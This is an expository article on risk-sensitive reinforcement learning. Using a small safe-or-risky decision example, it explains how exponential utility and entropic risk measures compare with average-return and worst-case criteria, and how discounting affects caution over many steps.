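# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and exponential utility as a defence against catastrophic outcomes

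## Average return and the outcomes it hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The standard objective is to maximize the average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes this objective to also account for the spread of possible outcomes. One method is exponential utility, which weights losses more heavily the larger they are. Another, which Neuneier and Mihatsch introduced in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998), gives more weight during learning to results that are worse than expected.

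Much of the interest in risk-sensitive methods comes from the fear of rare disasters. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) points out that algorithms that maximise average return can fail to avoid such disasters in tasks such as autonomous driving and medical treatment planning.

### States, actions and returns

The model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, chooses an action a, receives a single number r(s, a) as its reward, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

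The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 10. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

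The same policy can produce very different returns on different runs because the moves are random. The risk-neutral criterion ranks policies only by their mean return, so it ignores the variance and everything else about the distribution, as García and Fernández note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the worth of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

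Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over all next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. When γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. An agent that knows this solution needs no further planning, because it can simply take the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

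### A safe action and a risky one

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give a decision problem small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, one ordinary and one bad, and a discount factor γ of 0.9. In the ordinary state, the agent chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0 and keeps the agent in the ordinary state. The risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 0.01 probability of moving the agent to the bad state, where it stays forever and receives −10 at every step. The bad state's value is therefore −10 / (1 − 0.9) = −100.

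Write V for the worth of the ordinary state to an agent that takes the risky action every time. The Bellman equation gives

V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99 × V + 0.01 × (−100)) = 0.1 + 0.891 × V

and so V = 0.1/0.109, or about 0.917. Playing safe for one step and gambling from then on is worth 0.9 × 0.917, about 0.826. Playing safe for ever is worth 0. The risk-neutral agent gambles at every step.

If the disaster has probability p instead of 0.01, the same calculation gives V = (1 − 90p)/(0.1 + 0.9p). This is positive, so the agent keeps gambling, as long as p is below 1 in 90, or about 1.1%. More generally, if the bad state is worth −L, the agent gambles whenever 0.9 × p × L is less than 1. The choice depends only on the product of the disaster's probability and severity, so it would be the same if the disaster were a thousand times worse and a thousand times rarer.

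Few runs return anything close to the average of 0.917. If the agent falls into the bad state on its k-th risky action, its return is 10 − 110 × 0.9ᵏ. A fall on the first try gives −89, and a fall on the hundredth gives very nearly 10. About half of all runs return more than 9.9, about one in five returns less than zero, and about one in twenty returns less than −50. Every run eventually ends in the bad state (with probability 1), because the agent never stops gambling. But the average wait is 100 steps and the effective horizon is only 10, so most of these disasters come too late to lower the return much. Discounting is therefore a large part of why the gamble looks attractive.

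The average is still a reasonable criterion when many runs are pooled. Someone who runs a million independent copies of the agent and adds up the results will almost certainly collect a total within about 10% of 917,000, and has little reason to mind which copies fail. The average is a poorer guide when there is only one run and a failure can't be undone.

A larger penalty can make the risk-neutral agent play safe without changing the criterion. In the example, a penalty of −12 a step instead of −10 would be enough. But whoever sets the penalty needs to know which outcomes are disastrous and roughly how probable they are, since the agent would gamble again if disaster were half as likely. Neuneier and Mihatsch similarly object that punishing large losses more heavily through the rewards takes a significant amount of prior knowledge.

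### Learning the average from experience

The calculation above used the probability 0.01, which a learning agent does not have. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, finds the Q-values without it. The agent keeps a table of estimates. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it computes a prediction error δ and corrects one entry of the table:

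δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × δ

The first two terms of δ give the value of the step, based on the reward and the current estimate for the next state. The last term is the value the agent had expected. δ is positive when the step turns out better than expected and negative when it turns out worse. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each δ moves the estimate.

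*A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) gives conditions under which the estimates converge to the true Q-values. The main ones are that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

At the solution, the prediction errors average to zero, but they can differ greatly in size. In the example, when the estimate for the risky action is 0.917, nothing happens on 99 tries in 100, and the prediction error δ is about +0.908. On the remaining try the agent falls into the bad state, and δ is about −89.9. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors are +0.899 and −0.899. The update gives a unit of positive error the same weight as a unit of negative error, so many small positive errors cancel one large negative error.

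### The worst case

The opposite extreme is to judge a policy by the lowest return that has any positive probability. Heger brought this criterion to the field in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994), with the complaint that the expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions and that most researchers had not concerned themselves with the alternatives. Heger wrote in terms of costs, so that the aim was to minimise the largest possible cost. In terms of rewards, the Bellman equation becomes

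Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min max Q(s′, a′)

where the minimum runs over every next state s′ that has a probability above zero. The probabilities themselves have dropped out. All that remains of them is the distinction between possible and impossible.

García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's in which the policy with the highest expected return is not the one with the best worst-case return. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst possible return of 44 + 2γ. Another has an expected and worst possible return of 310 + 2γ. A risk-neutral agent chooses the first policy, which gains one unit on average but could return 266 units less than the second.

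In the safe-or-risky example, the worst outcome of the risky action is an immediate fall, which gives a return of 1 − 90 = −89. The worst outcome of the safe action is a return of 0, provided the agent keeps choosing it. The worst-case agent therefore never takes the risky action, whatever the probability of a fall. The table shows the return of an agent that always takes the risky action, compared with 0 for an agent that never does.

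| Probability of disaster per risky action | Average return | Lowest possible return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.999 | −89 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.02 | −89 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.917 | −89 |
| 1 in 90 | 0 | −89 |
| 1 in 50 | −6.78 | −89 |

Heger's learning rule for this criterion, Q̂-learning ("Q-hat learning"), is simpler than Q-learning:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ × max Q̂(s′, a′) )

The update lowers an estimate when experience turns out worse than the estimate and otherwise leaves it unchanged, with no step size or averaging. Because estimates never rise, an entry that began below its true value would stay there, so the starting values must be optimistic, as Littman and Szepesvári stress.

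Suppose the agent already knows that the bad state is worth −100 and starts the risky action at 10, the highest return the problem allows. Uneventful tries leave the estimate at 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 is 10. The first fall takes it to −89, and no later good outcomes can raise it. Under Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, the same fall would lower an estimate of 0.917 by about 9, and further uneventful tries would pull it up again. The worst-case learner keeps choosing the risky action until that first fall, because it guards only against bad events it has already met. Du and colleagues, who study the same criterion under the name Worst Path, face a related difficulty. They cannot build confidence intervals around a minimum, so they find it hard to say when an agent has seen enough to stop learning.

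### Why the worst case is seldom usable

An agent that judges each action by its worst possible outcome may reject every useful action, because each one could end badly. Neuneier and Mihatsch tested this on an artificial stock market. The price moved between 1 and 2 with a rising trend, and a sudden drop became more likely as the price rose. At each step the investor chose between stock and cash, which earned nothing. The worst-case policy never bought stock, because the price could always fall. It avoided every loss but made no money, and they judged it useless in practice.

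García and Fernández describe a 2003 test by Gaskett in which Q̂-learning had to reach a goal in a grid world with a cliff and random disturbances. It showed what they call "extreme pessimism", to a degree that could do more harm than good.

Early attempts to soften the criterion had their own problems. Heger proposed ignoring bad returns whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. This frees the agent to act, but it also means ignoring the rarest disasters, however severe they are. Gaskett changed the Q-learning update to use a weighted mixture of the values of the best and worst next actions, instead of the best alone. With equal weights, the agent in the cliff world was as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning, though it sometimes reached the goal.

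Gaskett's mixture would not help in the safe-or-risky example. With equal weights, the risky action is worth 0.526 and the safe one 0.431, and the risky action also has the higher value at every other weight. The mixture accounts for bad choices the agent might make later, but the danger here is a random transition into a state where the agent has no choices left.

Littman and Szepesvári's framework leaves much room for better compromises. They treat the average and the minimum as two ways to reduce the values of the possible next states to a single number. Many other summaries would also work. The Bellman equation still has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, as long as the summary is a non-expansion, meaning that its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input.

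Exponential utility and Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule both fall between the average and the worst case. Each has a parameter that sets how much risk matters. At zero, the criterion is the ordinary average, and it approaches the worst case as the parameter rises to its limit. An agent tuned to some point in between might take ordinary risks and still refuse ruinous ones. It is much less clear that the agent would refuse them when ruin is very improbable, because a criterion that takes probability into account may give a rare disaster too little weight.

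## Exponential utility applied to a single gamble

An exponential utility function gives each outcome x the score

u(x) = −e^(−βx)

where β is a positive number that sets the agent's aversion to risk. At β = 0.1, an outcome of 0 scores −1 and a loss of 100 scores −e¹⁰, or about −22,026. Each further loss of 10 multiplies the score by e, about 2.7. Gains matter far less. A gain of 100 raises the score from −1 to −0.00005, and no gain can raise it above 0. The agent chooses the option with the highest average score.

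Suppose a gamble loses 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise pays nothing. These are the probability of a fall and the value of the bad state in the safe-or-risky example, but here nothing happens after the gamble. The average outcome is −1, so a risk-neutral agent would accept the gamble for any payment above 1.

### From utility to a sure amount

At β = 0.1 the gamble's average score is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−22,026), or about −221.25. That number means little until it is back in units of reward. The certainty equivalent does this: it is the sure amount c that scores as much as the gamble. Writing X for the random outcome and E for the average over its probabilities, c solves

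−e^(−βc) = −E[e^(−βX)]

Taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives the entropic value, written ρ:

ρ(X) = −(1/β) × ln E[e^(−βX)]

The gamble's certainty equivalent is −10 × ln 221.25, or −53.99. The agent would accept a sure loss of up to about 54 to avoid the gamble, even though its average loss is only 1.

Many papers write the utility slightly differently. For example, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) uses (1/β) × (1 − e^(−βx)). This only shifts and rescales the utility, so it leads to the same choices and the same entropic value. It has the advantage of approaching x as β shrinks to zero.

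Because utility has a ceiling, larger gains hardly improve the gamble. If the 99 harmless outcomes in 100 each yielded a million instead of nothing, the entropic value would rise only from −53.99 to −53.95, and the agent would still accept a sure loss to avoid the gamble. This is desirable if the loss of 100 stands for an irreversible disaster, since no promised gain can make the agent accept the gamble, but it is absurd if the loss is a hundred dollars.

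### Between the average and the worst case

For small β, the exponential can be replaced by the first terms of its power series:

E[e^(−βX)] = 1 − β E[X] + (β²/2) E[X²] − …

The logarithm of this is −β E[X] + (β²/2)(E[X²] − E[X]²), plus terms in β³ and higher powers. The bracket is the variance of X. Dividing by −β gives

ρ(X) = E[X] − (β/2) Var[X] + higher terms

so the entropic value approaches the mean as β goes to zero. *RASR* (2022), a paper on planning under risk and model uncertainty, notes that the formula is exact without the higher terms when X has a normal distribution. It also gives a limit on the penalty for any outcome confined to a known range: the entropic value is never above the mean, and never below it by more than β/8 times the square of the range. The range here is 100, so at β = 0.001 the penalty cannot exceed 1.25. An agent with so small a β is nearly risk-neutral about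 this gamble.

The other limit follows from a simple pair of bounds. Let m be the worst outcome and p its probability. The average of e^(−βX) is at most e^(−βm), and it is at least p × e^(−βm), because the worst outcome alone contributes that much. Taking logarithms gives

m ≤ ρ(X) ≤ m + (1/β) × ln(1/p)

As β grows, the last term goes to zero and the entropic value falls toward the worst outcome, which is the value Heger's criterion assigns. For the gamble, ln(1/p) is 4.6, so at β = 0.1 the entropic value is at most 46 above the worst outcome.

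| β | Entropic value | Mean minus (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| 0.01 | −1.70 | −1.50 |
| 0.05 | −18.1 | −3.48 |
| 0.1 | −54.0 | −5.95 |
| 0.2 | −77.0 | −10.9 |
| 1 | −95.4 | −50.5 |
| 10 | −99.5 | −496 |

The mean-variance formula is accurate for this gamble only at very small β. At β = 0.1 it leaves out most of the penalty, and at β = 10 it gives a value far below the worst possible outcome. Adding more terms does not help at these values, because the series for this gamble converges only when β is below about 0.056. At β = 0.1, adding the third, fourth and fifth terms takes the total from −5.95 to −22, −61 and then −132. Describing exponential utility as a penalty on variance is therefore misleading for rare, large losses, where nearly all of the penalty comes from terms beyond the variance.

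Variance also treats deviations above and below the mean alike. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 has a mean of 1 and the same variance of 99 as the gamble. At β = 0.1 the mean-variance formula values the ticket at −3.95, so an agent that followed the formula would pay to avoid a ticket that can never lose money. The ticket's entropic value is +0.10, which is well below its mean but correctly positive.

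### Sure amounts and independent risks

*Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) shows that the premium an agent would pay to avoid a small gamble is about half the agent's local risk aversion times the gamble's variance. Local risk aversion at wealth x is −u″(x)/u′(x), the curvature of the utility function relative to its slope.

For exponential utility, u′(x) is βe^(−βx) and u″(x) is −β²e^(−βx), so the ratio −u″(x)/u′(x) is β at every level of wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Conversely, if the ratio is a positive constant β, then the logarithm of u′ is linear in x with slope −β, so u′ is proportional to e^(−βx). Integrating gives −e^(−βx), up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one, so no other utility function has this property.

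In practice, it means that adding a sure amount to every option never changes a choice. If the agent receives c whatever happens, the factor e^(−βc) comes out of the average, and

ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c

Every option's value rises by the same c, so their order stays the same. By contrast, a person with logarithmic utility would pay up to 4.6 to escape the gamble if their wealth were 101, but barely more than 1 if it were a million. The exponential agent would pay 54 in both cases. Economists often find this implausible as a description of people, who tend to mind a fixed loss less as they get richer. It is convenient for a learning agent, because the sure amount can be the reward it has already collected. The agent can ignore that amount when it chooses what to do next, which makes problems with many steps much easier.

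The same holds for risks unrelated to the choice. If X and Y are independent, the average of e^(−β(X+Y)) is the product of the separate averages, so ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y). *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that maximises expected utility and ignores independent background risks must have constant absolute risk aversion. It also proves that the only summaries of a bounded gamble that add up in this way and never fall when the outcomes improve are entropic values and weighted averages of them. This family includes risk-seeking values, where β is negative, and has the mean, the minimum and the maximum as limiting cases.

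Because the entropic measure is additive over independent risks, the premium per contract never falls as an insurer takes on more independent contracts, as Föllmer and Knispel (2011) describe in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*. Insurers normally expect it to fall towards the average loss. If an agent faces 1,000 independent copies of the gamble at once, the total loss averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 315. The agent would still pay 53,993 to escape, although the chance of losing more than that is below 1 in 10⁷⁸⁰.

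Dividing a pool of gambles among many agents does help. *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (2016) shows that equally risk-averse agents do best to split the total evenly. If 1,000 agents each contribute one copy of the gamble and bear a thousandth of the total loss, the entropic value per agent is −1.005. An exponential agent deployed in many copies doesn't get this benefit if it adds up the results of all its copies and applies the same β to the sum. It is then just as cautious about each gamble as if that gamble were the only one.

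### Reweighted probabilities

The entropic value responds unequally to changes in different outcomes. If an outcome x with probability p(x) improves by a small amount, the entropic value rises by that amount times

q(x) = p(x) × e^(−βx) / E[e^(−βX)]

These weights are positive and sum to 1, so they form a second set of probabilities. Each is the original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss.

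At β = 0.1, the loss receives a weight of 220.26/221.25, or about 99.6%, and the harmless outcome receives the remaining 0.4%. When comparing small changes to the gamble, the agent behaves like a risk-neutral agent that believes the loss has a 99.6% chance. Reducing the loss from 100 to 99 is worth 0.995 to it, while adding 1 to the harmless outcome is worth less than 0.005, even though that outcome happens 99 times in 100. The weight on the loss rises steeply with β, from 2.7% at β = 0.01 to just over 50% at β = 0.046.

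This reading applies to small changes, and it does not mean that the agent thinks the loss is almost certain. If the agent believed that, it would value the gamble at 99.6% of −100, or −99.6, but the entropic value is −54. The difference of about 45.6 can be interpreted by treating the reweighted probabilities as a rival model of the world.

### The worst average over rival models

Let P be the model that the agent assumes, with probabilities p(x), and let Q be any other model, with probabilities q(x). The relative entropy of Q from P is

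D(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) × ln( q(x)/p(x) )

It is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise. It measures how quickly data from Q would count against P: on average, each observation multiplies the odds in favour of Q by a factor of e to the power of D. The entropic value is also the solution of a minimisation over all such models:

ρ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/β) × D(Q‖P) }

where E_Q is the average under Q. An imaginary opponent picks the model to make the average as bad as possible, but pays a charge for moving away from P. A small β makes the charge high and keeps the opponent close to P. A large β makes it cheap to move. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, state this duality with the opposite sign convention, in which a negative β means risk aversion.

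The proof is short. Call the reweighted model of the previous section Q\*. By its definition, the logarithm of q\*(x)/p(x) is −βx − ln E[e^(−βX)]. Substituting this into the relative entropy and rearranging gives, for every Q,

E_Q[X] + (1/β) D(Q‖P) = ρ(X) + (1/β) D(Q‖Q\*)

The last term is zero when Q is Q\* and positive for every other model. The minimum is therefore the entropic value, and the opponent's best choice is the reweighted model.

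For the gamble, a rival model is just another probability of loss, so it is easy to check the formula by trying several:

| Probability of loss under Q | Average under Q | Charge at β = 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the assumed model) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −10 | 1.44 | −8.56 |
| 50% | −50 | 16.14 | −33.86 |
| 90% | −90 | 38.21 | −51.79 |
| 99.55% | −99.55 | 45.56 | −53.99 |
| 100% | −100 | 46.05 | −53.95 |

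The lowest sum is −53.99, which matches the entropic value. It occurs at a loss probability of 99.55%, which matches the reweighted probability. The penalty of 45.56 is the difference left unexplained above.

### Protection against a wrong model

The dual formula turns a taste for caution into a guarantee. Since the entropic value is a minimum over all models, no single model can give a lower sum. If the true model Q lies within relative entropy ε of the assumed one, then

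true average ≥ ρ(X) − ε/β

An agent that maximises the entropic value therefore raises a lower bound on its average return in every environment close enough to the one it assumed. Noorani and colleagues build on this inequality to bound the probability of a poor return when returns have a known maximum.

The guarantee can be loose. Suppose the true chance of loss is 10% instead of 1%, a relative entropy of 0.144. At β = 0.1 the floor is −53.99 − 1.44, or −55.4, while the true average is −10. Noorani and colleagues' bound puts the chance of the loss at no more than 55%. A smaller β gives a tighter guarantee for this error. At β = 0.024, the entropic value is −3.97 and the allowance for model error is 6.03, which puts the floor at exactly −10. Each β gives its best guarantee for one size of error. For this gamble, β = 0.1 is best for an error so large that one observation would typically raise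 the odds against the assumed model by a factor of about 95. Someone who has seen the gamble a few dozen times could rule out such an error, and by using β = 0.1 would be giving up return to guard against it.

Under exponential utility, disliking large losses and distrusting the model lead to the same formula, and a single number, β, controls both. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot tell whether it dislikes large losses or distrusts its model. Other theories separate the two. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Weber attribute ordinary risk aversion to the curvature of the utility function and aversion to model risk to the convexity of the risk measure.

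The idea of designing for the possibility that a model is slightly wrong comes from robust control, a branch of engineering. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* applies this idea to statistical decision theory. It separates uncertainty about which model in a family is right from the concern that each of those models is slightly wrong. The entropic value of a gamble with fixed probabilities addresses the second concern, because it is calculated from one model and allows for departures from it.

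At any β, the opponent never chooses a model Q that gives positive probability to an event with probability zero under P, because the ratio q/p, and therefore the relative entropy, would be infinite. Such an event has no effect in the direct formula either, because it adds 0 × e^(βL) to the average, however large the loss L. If the agent's model gives the loss of 100 probability zero, the gamble has an entropic value of 0 at every β.

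This covers errors about the size of a loss as well as its chance. An agent that assumes a worst loss of 100 in effect assigns a probability of zero to a loss of 200, so its guarantee does not apply to a world in which the larger loss can happen.

Föllmer (2026), in *Entropic Risk Measures on Wiener Space*, gives an example from finance. Wiener measure, a standard model of continuously fluctuating paths, fixes a path's quadratic variation, which measures how much it fluctuates, at one value with probability 1. Under this model, the entropic measure treats volatility as known and leaves out the risk that it differs. Föllmer replaces the usual penalty with a rescaled relative entropy that can stay finite for models the usual penalty rules out. A learning agent that estimates probabilities by counting what it has seen faces a similar danger from a disaster missing from its data.

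### Why β depends on the unit of reward

Risk theorists call a measure convex if diversification never increases risk. For values instead of costs, a weighted average of two gambles' payoffs must be worth at least the same weighted average of the gambles' values. The entropic value satisfies this condition. Splitting the gamble into two independent ones that each lose 50 with probability 0.01 leaves the mean payoff at −1 but raises the entropic value from −54.0 to −18.1.

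A coherent measure must also scale with the stakes, so that doubling every outcome doubles the value. The entropic value does not scale this way. When the loss doubles from 100 to 200, the average goes from −1 to −2, but the entropic value goes from −54.0 to −153.9. The penalty, which is the gap between the two, rises from 53 to 152.

Doubling a gamble at least doubles the penalty for risk. The original payoff is always the average of the doubled payoff and zero, so by convexity the original gamble is worth at least half as much as the doubled one. Doubling the gamble therefore at most doubles its value, while its average payoff doubles exactly. The penalty is the gap between the two, so it must at least double.

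*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) offers a reason to accept this in finance: when a market is short of buyers, a position several times as large can be more than proportionally risky. In the context of disasters, the disproportion is the purpose of the method. It has an awkward side effect, though, because changing the unit of reward also changes the size of every number. *RASR* gives the exact rule, which for any positive factor c is

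ρ with parameter β, applied to cX = c × (ρ with parameter cβ, applied to X)

Suppose the loss is 100 dollars. With β = 0.1 and losses measured in dollars, the entropic value is −54 dollars. With the same β and losses measured in cents, it is −99.54 dollars, close to the worst case. In thousands of dollars, it is −1.005 dollars, almost the plain average. β therefore describes an attitude to risk only together with a unit. 1/β is easier to interpret because it is the loss that multiplies the score by e, which is 10 dollars when losses are measured in dollars.

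*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) lists this dependence on reward scale among the entropic measure's practical limitations. Programmers often rescale rewards to make learning more stable, which leaves the best risk-neutral policy unchanged. But under exponential utility, multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the agent more risk-averse unless the programmer also divides β by 10. A value of β that works well in one task is also a poor guide to the right value in another task with different rewards.

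One way to remove the dependence is to replace the penalty on relative entropy with a limit. Föllmer and Knispel study a coherent measure of this kind, which takes the lowest average value under any model within a fixed relative entropy of the assumed one. The limit has no unit because relative entropy depends only on probabilities. With a limit of 0.144, the gamble is worth −10, and doubling the loss takes it to exactly −20. Pooling also improves the value per copy, which is about −1.17 for 1,000 independent copies and moves towards −1 as the number of copies grows. However, the measure is not additive across independent gambles, so the value of one gamble can depend on which other independent risks the agent faces.

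## Exponential utility over many steps

When an agent acts over many steps, the utility function scores the return, which is a sum of rewards. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the agent can compute the score one step at a time. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson used exponential utility in this way for planning.

Take a task of fixed length with no discounting. Let Wₙ(s) be the smallest average of e^(−β × return) that the agent can achieve from state s with n steps left. Smaller is better, because the utility is minus this average. With no steps left, W₀ is 1, and before that

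Wₙ(s) = min over a of { e^(−βr(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Wₙ₋₁(s′) }

The ordinary Bellman equation adds the reward to the average value of the next state. This one multiplies the next state's average score by a factor that depends on the reward. Write ρ[β](X) for the entropic value of X with parameter β. Taking logarithms and dividing by −β turns the equation into

Vₙ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + ρ[β]( Vₙ₋₁(s′) ) }

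which is the Bellman equation with the entropic value in place of the mean.

Suppose the safe-or-risky example has a fixed end and no discounting. At β = 0.1, the agent gambles only on the last three steps, when a fall would reduce the return by at most 20. With four steps left, a fall would reduce it by 30, and the agent plays safe. A risk-neutral agent starts gambling with ten steps left.

Neither equation mentions the rewards that the agent has already collected, because under exponential utility a sure amount never changes a choice.

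For tasks without a fixed end, Howard and Matheson give a second method, which finds the stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) with the highest certainty equivalent per step. They measure it per step because the certainty equivalent of the total reward may be infinite. Suppose each step in some state gives a reward of −10, and the agent leaves that state with probability one half after each step. The average total reward is −20. But at β = 0.1, each further step is half as likely but multiplies the score by about 2.7, so the average score is infinite and the entropic value is minus infinity.

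### Why other utilities need a record of past rewards

Koenig and Simmons (1993) show in *Utility-Based Planning* that replacing every reward with its utility in the ordinary Bellman equation usually gives wrong answers. At β = 0.1, ten losses of 10 would score −2.7 each, or −27 in all, while a single loss of 100 would score −22,026. The two should have the same score, because the total loss is 100 in both cases.

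Koenig and Simmons also show that, for most utility functions, the best action can depend on the total the agent has accumulated so far. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility should reject a 1% risk of losing 100 in return for earning 2 if it has collected 101 so far, but accept it if it has collected a million. The state of the environment may be the same in both cases, so no rule based on that state alone can be right in both.

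The remedy is to make the running total part of the state. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this works for any continuous, increasing utility function. The planning problem becomes much larger, because the agent must plan over pairs of a state and a running total. Under exponential utility the running total factors out of their equations, leaving Howard and Matheson's equation. With discounting, the general method also needs a third component, because a reward's effect on the total depends on when it arrives.

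Some criteria don't break down into steps even then. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, give a two-step example in which the agent maximises its average return subject to at least a 50% chance of a positive return. The best policy averages 1.32. To find it, the agent has to plan for all the intermediate states together, because how much risk it can take in one depends on how likely it was to reach the others. If it instead meets the 50% requirement separately in each intermediate state, it can plan backwards, but the average falls to 1.29. If the agent may not randomise, the same change lowers the average from 1.12 to 0.92.

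Marthe and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that generalised means are the only criteria an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards in a task with a fixed end and no discounting. A generalised mean applies an increasing function to each outcome, averages the results and then applies the inverse function, as certainty equivalents do. The result holds even for distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns and can evaluate other criteria approximately.

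Among generalised means, only the ordinary mean and the certainty equivalents of exponential utility suit an agent that keeps no record of past rewards. Under any other, adding the same sure amount to every option can change the agent's choice, so the agent would need to know how much reward it had already collected. This is the main practical reason to use exponential utility in problems with many steps.

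### Discounting makes caution fade

The most direct way to combine exponential utility with discounting is to apply it once to the whole discounted return. This is the static objective. The return from the next step onwards now enters the total multiplied by γ. By the scaling rule for entropic values, ρ[β](γX) equals γ × ρ[βγ](X), so multiplying the stakes by γ has the same effect on the agent's caution as multiplying β by γ. The Bellman equation becomes

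V(s, β) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × ρ[βγ]( V(s′, βγ) ) }

The value of a state at one level of risk aversion depends on the values of the next states at a lower level. After t steps, the effective risk-aversion parameter is β × γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a β of 0.1 falls to 0.035 after ten steps and to about 0.0005 after fifty. The best action in a given state can therefore change over time even if the environment does not. *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (Jaquette, 1976) showed that the optimal policy need not be stationary, and Chung and Sobel extended the theory in 1987.

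Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, illustrate this with an endless series of lotteries, each with a prize of 7. Before each one, the agent chooses among three terms:

- pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning
- pay nothing for a 50% chance
- receive 1 and take a 20% chance

A risk-neutral agent would always pay for the better odds. With β = 1 and γ = 0.95, the best plan is to take the sure payment in the first four lotteries and pay for the better odds from then on. Early on, the prize is large compared with 1/β. Because utility has a ceiling, most of that prize adds little utility, and the 20% chance of paying and winning nothing matters a lot. Later, discounting shrinks the stakes until the agent is nearly risk-neutral.

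This plan has an entropic value of 22.8, compared with 21.4 for always paying and 15.6 for always taking the sure payment. To carry out the plan, the agent has to keep count of the steps. If it recalculated before each lottery with β set back to 1, it would face the first lottery's problem every time and always take the sure payment, even though it had planned for 22.8 at every stage. This is the time inconsistency of the static objective, and an agent avoids it by letting β shrink on schedule.

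Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. Jaquette had already stated this result, but the original proof contained an incorrect inequality, which they repaired. Once β × γᵗ is small enough, one of the risk-neutral optimal policies stays optimal from then on. If there are several such policies, risk aversion only determines which of them to use.

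This result is discouraging for rare disasters. In the safe-or-risky example with β = 0.1, the best static plan is to play safe for the first 37 steps and gamble at every step after that. The agent then eventually falls into the bad state with probability 1. A larger β only postpones the gambling, and multiplying β by ten adds about 22 steps. This plan is optimal under the static objective because a fall after step 37 lowers the discounted return by less than 2. It is acceptable only if a permanent disaster matters less because it comes later, and many people who worry about catastrophes would say that it doesn't.

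Computing a static plan takes more work than solving an ordinary Bellman equation, because each value depends on another at a smaller β, in an infinite chain. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, cut the chain off after enough steps to guarantee a chosen accuracy. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of one over the permitted error. Earlier methods turned the problem into a risk-neutral one with a continuous range of states and typically lacked such a guarantee.

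### A nested objective with constant caution

To stop caution from fading, the agent can use the same β at every step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × ρ[β]( max Q(s′, a′) )

This objective is called nested because each state's value contains an entropic value of later values, which themselves contain entropic values. The only change from the static equation is that β no longer shrinks. In *On the Optimality of Structured Policies in Countable Stage Decision Processes* (1975), Porteus gave conditions under which a discounted problem of this form, with constant risk aversion, has an optimal stationary policy.

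The nested equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. If no next state's value changes by more than d, the entropic value can't change by more than d either, because it never falls when outcomes improve and it rises by exactly d when every outcome rises by d. This makes the entropic value a non-expansion in Littman and Szepesvári's sense. Multiplying by γ makes the whole update a contraction, so each pass shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. The solution doesn't depend on the time step, so the agent can take the action with the highest Q-value in its current state at every step. Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz (2017) prove in *A Note on a New Class of Recursive Utilities* that a stationary optimal policy also exists for much more general sets of states.

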